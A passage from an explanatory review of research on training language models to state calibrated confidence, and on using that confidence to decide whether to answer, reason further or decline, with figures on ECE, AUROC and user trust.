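| Grade-school math (GSM8K) | 86% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 91% | 0.09 | 0.30 |

RLCR helped most on hard questions. When asked who won an oceanography award in 2018, both models named the wrong person. The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward reported 100% confidence, while the RLCR model reported 25%.

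On the common-sense questions, RLCR made calibration worse. A model that is right 91% of the time can be overconfident by at most 9 points, so most of the 0.30 calibration error must be underconfidence. By the same reasoning, most of the error on the obscure facts must be overconfidence. The trained model therefore still showed the hard-easy effect. The other model looked well calibrated on common sense only because it was nearly always certain and the questions were easy.

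On unfamiliar tasks, the classifier's average ECE was only slightly worse than RLCR's, but RLCR better distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.68 compared with 0.58. A classifier trained with squared error was especially inconsistent, with an ECE of 0.06 on the obscure facts and 0.63 on grade-school math. This suggests that it had learned a level of confidence that happened to suit one test and not the other. Kadavath and colleagues had a similar problem when they trained P(IK), their estimate of whether a model knows the answer, only on trivia.

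Damani and colleagues suggest several reasons why RLCR might transfer better. The model can reason about its uncertainty, and it uses the same internal representations for the answer and the confidence. Its accuracy also changes during training, so it has to keep adjusting its confidence instead of learning the errors of a fixed model. The experiments don't establish how much each reason matters.

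RLCR's advantage was smaller after training on math. On math tests, the classifiers matched its ECE of 0.10 and had a much better AUROC (0.78 versus 0.67). On unfamiliar tasks, RLCR's ECE was 0.25 and the better classifier's was 0.27. The classifier approach requires running two large models, so RLCR needs less compute even where it isn't more accurate.

### Training every possible number at once

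Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's confidence through the numbers it happens to write. Li and colleagues' method, ConfTuner, instead uses the probability the model gives to every whole number from 0 to 100 when it is about to state a percentage. If the model gives probability wᵢ to the number i, the loss is

Σ wᵢ × (c − i/100)²

This is the model's average squared error if it drew its confidence from those probabilities. Suppose the true chance of being right is 70%. A model that always reports 70% has an average loss of 0.21, and one that reports 60% half the time and 80% half the time has an average loss of 0.22. Li and colleagues prove that the loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to the true chance.

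They trained three models on HotpotQA and tested them on it and four other question sets. The last two columns give the average over those four.

| Model | ECE before, HotpotQA | ECE after, HotpotQA | ECE before, other tasks | ECE after, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

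The method nearly eliminated Llama's calibration error on the training task but left most of Qwen's, although the theorem applies equally to both. The theorem identifies the best possible result of training but doesn't guarantee that training will reach it.

The training also carried over to confidence expressed in words. When the researchers asked for "high", "medium" or "low" confidence instead of a percentage, the models trained on percentages were better than the comparison models at separating right answers from wrong ones.

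### Training a model to know what it knows

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) trained a model to report a form of pre-attempt confidence. They asked the model a trivia question in one conversation. In a separate conversation, where it couldn't see its answer, they asked whether it knew the answer, and it had to say "yes" or "no". The model got one point if its answer was right and another if its "yes" or "no" correctly indicated whether the answer was right.

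If an answer has probability p of being right, saying "yes" earns 2p points on average and saying "no" earns 1, so the model should say "yes" only when p is above 50%. The model gains nothing by answering wrongly on purpose and then saying "no", because "no" earns one point whether the answer is right or wrong.

The researchers' method, ESMA, makes many copies of the model with small random changes to its parameters, scores each copy, and moves the model toward the changes that scored best. It then repeats the process from the new model. They used this method instead of ordinary reinforcement learning because the reward compares two separate conversations.

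To measure discrimination, they used a version of d′ that compares how often the model answers "yes" on questions it gets right and on questions it gets wrong. With training, this score rose from 0.64 to 0.94 in Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.29 to 1.02 in a three-billion-parameter version. GPT-5.2 scored 0.94 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.95 without this training. The trained small models therefore discriminated about as well as those two models, although their trivia accuracy was far lower.

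The score for Qwen2.5-7B doesn't measure the model's overall tendency to say "yes," which increased with training. Before training, the model claimed to know the answer to 48% of the questions it got right and 24% of those it got wrong. Afterward, it claimed to know 81% and 47%. It separated the two groups better, but it also claimed to know the answer to nearly half the questions it got wrong.

Park and colleagues also checked whether the model was just reacting to familiar-looking questions. They taught it invented facts, then trained it with ESMA on ordinary trivia, and it became better at recognizing which invented facts it knew. This is good evidence that the training improved a more general ability than recognizing which trivia questions are hard. The answers were short and required little reasoning, so the experiment is closer to fast judgment than the work on math is.

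### Separate targets before and after reasoning

CALIBER, the method of Finlay and colleagues, trains a model to state its confidence twice in the same response, once before it reasons and once after it answers. The target for the first number is the share of the model's attempts at the question that succeed, and the target for the second is the result of that attempt, 100% if the answer is right and 0% if it is wrong. The reward for each number is based on its squared error from the target, and the model still earns a point for a right answer.

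On math problems, the post-answer confidence of a seven-billion-parameter model had an ECE of 0.028, compared with 0.092 for RLCR under the same conditions. Accuracy was 78.0% and 78.6%, respectively. With a 30-billion-parameter model, the ECEs were much closer, at 0.022 and 0.029. These figures may be somewhat optimistic for every method, because the researchers used the math test, though not the other tests, to choose the best version of each model.

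To test whether the targets mattered, the researchers swapped them, training the model's first number on the individual result and its second on the average. On math, the swap made little difference to the smaller model. But on all three unfamiliar tests, both models had a lower ECE with the original targets. On trivia, for example, the larger model's ECE was 0.11 with the original targets and 0.26 with the swapped ones.

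The model revised its confidence slightly based on its reasoning. On unfamiliar tests, the smaller model's confidence rose by an average of 5 percentage points when its answer was right and fell by 4 points when it was wrong.

### Confidence in the reasoning

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, ask the model for its confidence in its reasoning, r, as well as in its answer, q. They subtract a penalty from the RLCR reward. If the answer is right, the penalty is a × (q − r)², which is smallest when the two numbers agree. If the answer is wrong, the penalty is b × r², which discourages confidence in reasoning that led to an error. The weights a and b set the size of the penalties.

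In tests on Qwen2.5-7B, this lowered ECE from RLCR's 0.22 to 0.18 on math and from 0.20 to 0.16 on unfamiliar tasks. It also recovered most of the accuracy that RLCR had lost in these tests compared with the right-or-wrong reward.

The extra penalties have a side effect, however, because the best confidence to state is no longer the true chance of being right. If both weights are 1, the reward is highest when

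q = p / (1 + p(1 − p))

A model with a 70% chance of being right should then report 58%. Any smaller weight also lowers the reported confidence, but by less. This helps an overconfident model but would make a calibrated one underconfident. It could explain part of the improvement in ECE, especially as AUROC on unfamiliar tasks was 0.54 with either method. For Qwen3-8B, AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.69 on unfamiliar tasks and from 0.76 to 0.83 on math, so the method did more than lower that model's reported confidence.

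All these methods attach confidence to one answer. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) extend RLCR to several answers, each with its own confidence, such as 40% for tuberculosis and 30% each for pneumonia and bronchitis. They report better calibration for the set of answers. On a medical task, the model's three diagnoses included an average of 0.77 correct ones, compared with 0.65 when an RLCR model was asked three times. But the first diagnosis was right only 43% of the time, down from 55%, so the method is better suited to listing possibilities than to giving a single answer.

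### Why models keep stating the same few numbers

A reward can only reinforce what a model already does at least occasionally. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, collected ten responses per math problem from three models before any calibration training. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 50%, and even for wrong answers, most stated confidences were one of a few high values.

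After the researchers trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, with RLCR, it still reported only a few different confidence values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of math problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. The training reduced the model's overconfidence on average, but the model did not learn to adjust its confidence much for difficulty.

Their explanation is mathematical. When training adjusts how likely the model is to state a given number, the size of the adjustment is proportional to

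(chance of stating the number) × (its average reward − the overall average reward)

Suppose an answer has a 40% chance of being right, and the model gives "95%" in 99% of cases and "40%" in the other 1%. Giving "40%" gets a much better reward, but training adjusts the model toward it by only 0.003. If the model gave each number half the time, the adjustment would be 0.076, about 25 times as large. With the original 99% and 1% split, there is also a 72% chance that the model never gives "40%" in 32 attempts at the question, in which case the attempts provide no evidence that "40%" would have been better.

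ConfTuner avoids the second problem because its loss includes every number, whether or not the model writes it. But it adjusts them by the same formula, so it still changes the probability of a rarely used number only slightly. That may be one reason it improved Qwen2.5-7B so little. Finlay and colleagues had a related problem: pre-attempt confidence collapsed to a handful of values early in training. To prevent this in the smaller model, they had to train pre-attempt confidence alone for 400 of the 500 steps.

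Wang and colleagues propose CalibSFT, a training stage before reinforcement learning that teaches the model to use the whole confidence scale. The model answers each question 50 times. The target confidence for each answer is the average of the share of all 50 answers that were right and that answer's own score (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If 60% of the answers are right, the right ones get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%, so the average target across all 50 is still 60%. The researchers then select equal numbers of examples for each target. They train the model to state the target confidence in every example, but to imitate its earlier reasoning only in those where the answer was right.

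Adding this stage before RLCR lowered ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 on math and from 0.31 to 0.18 on unfamiliar tasks. Accuracy rose slightly. The stage also improved average ECE and AUROC for all four other reinforcement-learning methods the researchers tried.

Their claim that Qwen3-8B wasn't learning to tell its right answers from its wrong ones during RLCR training is harder to assess. They base it on their report that AUROC did not rise during training, but in their own final comparison, RLCR had an AUROC of 0.82 on math, compared with 0.72 for the original model. The narrow range of numbers seems to limit RLCR without preventing all improvement in discrimination.

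### Better discrimination or different numbers

A model can reduce its expected calibration error (ECE) just by lowering all its confidence scores, which wouldn't help anyone find its mistakes. The table compares models before and after calibration training.

| Training and test | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR, Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
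| RLCR trained on HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B, unfamiliar tasks | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| RLCR trained on math, Qwen2.5-7B, unfamiliar tasks (Lee and Lee) | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| CALIBER, 7B model, math | 0.208 | 0.028 | 0.644 | 0.806 |
| CALIBER, 7B model, graduate-level science | 0.419 | 0.093 | 0.584 | 0.585 |
| CALIBER, 30B model, graduate-level science | 0.248 | 0.025 | 0.626 | 0.731 |
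| CalibSFT alone, Qwen3-8B, unfamiliar tasks | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

ECE fell sharply in every row, but AUROC did not always rise. On graduate-level science, CALIBER cut the smaller model's ECE by more than three-quarters but left its AUROC unchanged. On unfamiliar tasks, CalibSFT without reinforcement learning nearly halved ECE but lowered AUROC. Both results would look like successes to someone who checked only ECE.

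Reporting nearly the same confidence every time can also produce a low ECE, as it did for judge A. Finlay and colleagues trained one 30-billion-parameter model to state its confidence only before attempting a problem. On math, its ECE was 0.023, almost as good as CALIBER's, but its AUROC was 0.51. The model had learned roughly how often it was right overall, but its confidence barely distinguished the problems it would get right from those it would get wrong.

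Where discrimination did improve, the training may mostly have taught the model to report information it already had. After training with the right-or-wrong reward, Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50 on HotpotQA, but the average probability of its answer's tokens had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly better than the 0.69 for stated confidence after RLCR. On the unfamiliar tasks, however, stated confidence after RLCR had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.60 for the token probabilities, so RLCR can't simply have taught the model to report those probabilities.

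In another experiment that supports this conclusion, Damani and colleagues trained classifiers of three sizes to predict errors from a model's written response, with or without the model's analysis of its own uncertainty. The analysis helped the two smaller classifiers by making evidence already in the solution easier to use. It didn't help the largest, which could apparently find that evidence in the solution itself.

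### Whether deployed models use this training

The models in these studies had between 1.5 billion and 30 billion parameters and were trained as experiments. Finlay and colleagues work at Cohere Labs, part of a company that develops language models, but they describe research runs, not the training of a product. It is unclear whether any developer rewards calibrated confidence when training a model for deployment.

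Testing a commercial model from the outside can't show whether rewarding calibrated confidence improved its calibration. Claude Opus became better calibrated between versions 4.1 and 4.6 on ffrench-Constant and colleagues' test. But a model's calibration can also improve because its accuracy has risen closer to its confidence, as happened with Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA. The developer would have to disclose what it rewarded and, ideally, compare the same model with and without that reward on tasks the model hadn't trained on.

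## Using a reliability estimate to accept, rethink or decline

Someone who has a quick answer and an estimate of its reliability can give the answer, think again or decline. Low confidence means the answer may well be wrong, but not that more thought would correct it, so confidence alone doesn't determine the best choice.

### When thinking again is worth the cost

Let p be the chance that the first answer is right. Suppose that thinking again corrects a wrong answer with probability f and spoils a right one with probability s. The expected gain in accuracy is

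gain = (1 − p) × f − p × s

If a right answer is worth v more than a wrong one, and thinking again costs k, it pays to think again when

v × gain > k

Suppose a right answer is worth $1, and a person who has multiplied two numbers in their head is 40% confident in the result. Working it out on paper would take 5 cents' worth of their time, correct 60% of wrong results and spoil 5% of right ones. This would raise the chance of a right answer by 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.34, which is worth 34 cents, so the person should take the time.

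Suppose the same person is 40% confident about the year an obscure scientist was born. If there is no book to consult, thinking longer might correct 2% of wrong guesses and make 2% of right ones wrong. This would raise the chance of a right answer by 0.004, which is worth less than half a cent, so thinking longer isn't worthwhile.

Thinking again can also do harm when confidence is high. If the person is 95% confident in the multiplication, the gain is 0.05 × 0.6 − 0.95 × 0.05, or about −0.02, because few answers are wrong to begin with and rethinking changes some of the many right ones to wrong ones. People also change some right answers to wrong ones when they rethink after a weak feeling of rightness, as on the logic problems described earlier.

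If declining is possible, a second look can be worthwhile even when it never improves the answer. Under the scoring Kalai and colleagues propose, with a threshold of 75%, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3, and declining earns nothing. Someone who is 60% confident should therefore decline. But if they could give up 0.1 points to find out for certain whether the answer is right, and then answer only if it is, they would earn 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 points on average.

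### Answering only some questions

Selective answering means declining the questions one is least certain about. It avoids errors but also loses some right answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with calibrated confidence, giving 40 answers at 95%, 25 at 80%, 20 at 60% and 15 at 33%. It gets 75 right. The table shows the results if it declines every question where its confidence is below a cut-off. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and the error rate is the share of those answers that are wrong.

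| Cut-off | Coverage | Error rate | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 25% | 0 of 75 |
| 60% | 85% | 18% | 5 of 75 |
| 80% | 65% | 11% | 17 of 75 |
| 95% | 40% | 5% | 37 of 75 |

The model's confidence is well calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.81, but reducing its error rate to 5% requires withholding about half of its correct answers.

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, use the term "utility tax" for the right answers lost when a model withholds answers to reduce errors. They simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate. Cutting the error rate to 5% meant discarding 52% of its right answers at an AUROC of 0.71 and about 28% at 0.85. The loss fell below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more. In the studies they reviewed, AUROCs for factual questions were mostly between 0.70 and 0.85.

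Yona and colleagues conjecture that, for facts recalled without tools, models may lack the information to separate their right answers from their wrong ones much better than this. On one set of math problems, by contrast, agreement among repeated answers had an AUROC of about 0.95. The loss of right answers also depends on how confidence is distributed, so it can differ between two signals with the same AUROC. Yona and colleagues therefore recommend plotting the whole curve of errors against right answers lost.

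Selective answering sometimes requires only a ranking of answers by confidence. An editor who has time to check 15 of 100 answers needs to know which 15 are the least certain, and it doesn't matter whether the model rates them at 33% or 85%. Someone who has already checked a sample of answers can also find the confidence cut-off that gives a 5% error rate, even if the ratings aren't accurate as probabilities, provided that future questions resemble the sample.

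Calibrated numbers are necessary when the decision depends on the size of the risk. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, the person has to know whether an answer's chance of being right is above or below 75%. Calibrated numbers are also necessary for choosing between two models' answers, because answers rated 80% by one model may be right more often than answers rated 80% by the other. But calibration isn't enough, since a constant figure like judge A's 70% gives no basis for choosing which questions to decline.

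### Whether low confidence makes a model decline

A model might decline to answer for reasons unrelated to its confidence, for example because a question contains a rare name. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether confidence affects that decision.

GPT-4o first answered 1,000 four-option factual questions with no way to decline, and got 63.7% right. The researchers calculated its confidence from its output probabilities, which they calibrated with temperature scaling. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option for declining. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although they all had one.

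GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions. Its confidence in the first round was a far better predictor of which ones it declined than the questions' difficulty, their content or how much relevant text a search could find. At 77% confidence, it was equally likely to answer or decline.

But declining 56.6% of the questions raised accuracy on the rest only to 69.1%. The researchers report an AUROC of 0.90 for GPT-4o's confidence on a separate set of questions. Under the signal-detection model, declining the 56.6% of questions with the lowest confidence should have raised accuracy above 90%. GPT-4o's decisions were related to its confidence, but it used far less of the available information than it could have. The misleading warning may partly explain this, since it prompted the model to look for a problem that didn't exist.

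A correlation between confidence and declining doesn't prove that one causes the other, so the researchers also manipulated confidence directly. They used Gemma 3 27B because steering requires access to a model's activations. They took 50 questions that the model had answered correctly, 25 on which it strongly preferred its answer to declining and 25 on which the preference was weak. They then calculated the difference between the two groups' average activations, and added or subtracted it while the model worked on 500 other questions.

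| Steering | Declined | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest toward low confidence | 66.5% | 59.2% |
| None | 28.2% | – |
| Strongest toward high confidence | 7.0% | 53.7% |

The steering greatly changed how often the model declined but changed its accuracy only slightly. The figures imply that about 51% of the extra answers it gave under high-confidence steering were right, so it could answer many of the questions it had declined. This is unsurprising, because Gemma's confidence had an AUROC of only 0.62 on these questions.

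Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the steering effect to a shift in confidence from declining toward the real answers, and 26% to a change in what the model does at a given level of confidence. The 67% figure is hard to interpret because their measure of confidence includes the probability of the "decline" option, which is almost the decision itself. The steering pattern has a similar problem because it came from questions that differed in how much the model preferred answering to declining. It could therefore reflect a general inclination to decline as well as doubt about a particular answer. The experiment is good evidence that an internal state related to confidence controls declining, but weaker evidence that this state is an estimate of how likely the model is to be right.

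In a final experiment, the researchers told the models to decline whenever their confidence was below a given threshold. Higher thresholds made GPT-4o decline more often, but it didn't apply them literally. With a threshold of only 46%, it still declined about half the time when its confidence was 80%. Gemma rarely declined until the researchers reworded the instruction, choosing the most effective of 20 versions. So someone who tells a model to answer only if it is 80% sure can't assume that it will use that cut-off.

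### Whether low confidence leads to more reasoning

Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, gave nine models 100 problems involving text, code or images. Each model rated its chance of success before trying and its answer afterward. In most models, accuracy rose with both ratings. But no model consistently reasoned longer when its confidence was low. Anthropic's models often wrote shorter reasoning for problems they were confident about, while several open models wrote longer reasoning for them.

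The results for any one model are imprecise because there were only 30 to 40 problems at each level of confidence. Also, spending little effort on a doubtful problem is not always a mistake, since more effort may not help. To test whether it does, the researchers built an external controller that decides for the model whether to spend more effort.

1. The model rates its chance of success without starting to solve the problem.
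2. It solves the problem, rates its answer and gives a reason for the rating.
3. A small classifier uses the two ratings to accept the answer or ask for another attempt. The researchers fitted it on the 100 problems, none of which appeared in the later tests.
4. Before another attempt, the model sees its earlier answers, ratings and reasons, but not its earlier reasoning. The prompt tells it to try a different method.
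5. If there are several attempts, a separate judging step picks one without seeing the ratings.

They tested the controller with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 1,859 questions in science, programming and visual reasoning. They also tested an aggregator, which always collects four independent attempts and then chooses an answer, and Self-Refine, in which the model criticizes and revises its own solution. The last column shows the extra cost per question divided by the gain in accuracy over a single attempt.

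| Method | Accuracy | Average attempts | Cost per question | Cost per extra right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 48.3% | 1.0 | $0.29 | – |
| Self-Refine | 52.4% | 1.5 | $0.45 | about $4 |
| Controller | 56.9% | 2.4 | $0.78 | about $6 |
| Aggregator | 53.7% | 4.0 | $1.42 | about $21 |

The controller was more accurate than the aggregator and cost little more than half as much. But by the rule for rethinking, the best choice depends on how much a right answer is worth. A single attempt is best below about $4, and Self-Refine is best between about $4 and $7. Moving from Self-Refine to the controller costs about $7 for each additional right answer, so the controller is best only when a right answer is worth more than that.

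The gains depended strongly on the model's confidence in its first answer. Accuracy rose from 16% to 42% on low-confidence problems and from 36% to 55% on medium-confidence ones, but fell from 67% to 64% on high-confidence ones. For Sonnet 4.6, then, low confidence was a sign that more work would help.

It is less clear how much the ratings themselves contributed, because the controller also changes how the model tries again and how it chooses among its attempts. The researchers tested this on only 100 questions. The full controller got 47.0% right, compared with 45.7% for a version that made the same number of attempts but assigned the extra ones at random. The 95% confidence interval for the full controller ran from 37% to 57%, so the test can't establish that the ratings helped.

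Self-ratings weren't a reliable way to pick the best of several answers to the same problem. On the 100 questions, choosing the highest-rated of four attempts got 44.0% right, the same as a single attempt. The ratings barely varied within a problem, with a typical standard deviation of 0.048, compared with 0.270 across problems. A model might rate all its attempts at a hard problem near 40% and those at an easy one near 90%. Such ratings are useful for deciding where to spend effort but not for choosing among the results, which is why the judging step doesn't include them.

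The controller may not work as well with other models. Cao and colleagues tried it only on Sonnet 4.6, which was also the only one of the nine models to pass all of their tests of discrimination and calibration. Most of the others could rank their answers fairly well but stated confidence levels that were far from their accuracy. A fitted classifier can correct those levels, but it can't do much for a model like Gemma 4, whose ratings before an attempt were barely better than chance (AUROC 0.53).

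A difference in the tasks may explain why models use confidence to decline but not to reason longer. Kumaran and colleagues listed declining among the answers, so the model had only to choose it, whereas Cao and colleagues gave the models no explicit choice about how long to reason.

### Choosing whether to reason at all

The controller can use a rating of a finished answer, but a model that decides before answering whether to reason has only the question. Tan, He and colleagues (2025) studied this decision in *The Zero-Step Thinking*, using the 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, an open reasoning model. They made the models skip their reasoning by inserting an empty reasoning trace or a brief statement that the model had finished thinking.

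| 7B model | Accuracy with reasoning | Accuracy without | Tokens with reasoning | Tokens without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math | 92.3% | 87.6% | 1,687 | 268 |
| Graduate-level science | 47.5% | 19.2% | 8,447 | 688 |

Reasoning uses almost the same number of extra tokens per additional right answer on the easy math questions (about 30,000) as on the hard science questions (about 27,000). It helps less often on the math, but it is also much shorter there. Deciding by subject when to use reasoning would therefore achieve little, and a good method has to identify the individual questions on which reasoning changes the answer.

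Asking the model to assess itself was unreliable. One method, which asked whether it already had enough information to answer, always led to full reasoning and saved nothing. When another method asked for its confidence, the 7B model skipped reasoning on 54.5% of the science questions, and its accuracy on them fell to 29.3%.

Methods based on the model's internal signals did better. One, which used the uncertainty in the probabilities of a trial answer, skipped reasoning on 26.8% of the science questions, saved 21% of the tokens and kept accuracy at 48.0%. But it saved only a small share of the tokens on grade-school math, and no method was best for every model and test. Tan and colleagues chose the cut-offs for these methods by hand to show their best performance, so someone who had to set a cut-off in advance would probably get worse results.

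The choice mattered less for the 32B model because it often reasoned at length even when told that it had finished. On grade-school math, it wrote 1,280 tokens in no-reasoning mode and 1,453 in normal mode, with almost identical accuracy.

### What users make of a model's confidence

A model that is unsure can also give its answer with a warning and let the user decide what to do. Yona and colleagues favor this option because declining every answer held with 60% confidence throws away the 60% that are right. They want the wording to match the model's internal confidence, so that "I'm not sure" means the model might well give a conflicting answer if asked again. The model would still sound confident about an error it repeats every time. They also argue that models need to be aware of their own uncertainty to decide when to search for information and how far to trust what they find.

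A warning is useful only if people interpret it correctly. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared how well models' output probabilities indicate whether their answers are right with how well users can judge this from the models' explanations. Across two experiments, 301 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answer, but not the model's own probability, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

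In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' usual explanations. The table compares how well the models' probabilities and the users' estimates separated right answers from wrong ones.

| Model | AUROC, model's probability | AUROC, users' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o (small version) | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The users were only slightly better than chance at judging the answers, and they generally overestimated the models' accuracy. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were not significantly better. The models are now old, and the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models' confidence was low, so the gap may be larger or smaller in everyday use.

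In the second experiment, 179 people read explanations that varied in length and in how sure they sounded. People trusted an answer less when it began with "I am not sure" than when it began with "I am sure", so they understood the wording. But they also trusted longer explanations more, even though length didn't help them recognize errors. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a statement of confidence.

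Steyvers and colleagues propose choosing the wording according to the model's probability. They evaluated this using ratings from the second experiment rather than new participants, keeping only those where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In this subset, people's estimates were closer to the models' accuracy and better at separating right answers from wrong ones than in the first experiment. People who knew that the wording was informative might rely on it more, but the study can't confirm this.

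Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved people's estimates, but it did not make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, people agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that an answer was doubtful didn't help people who had no better answer of their own. Looking up the answer or asking an expert could have helped, but they couldn't do either in the experiment.
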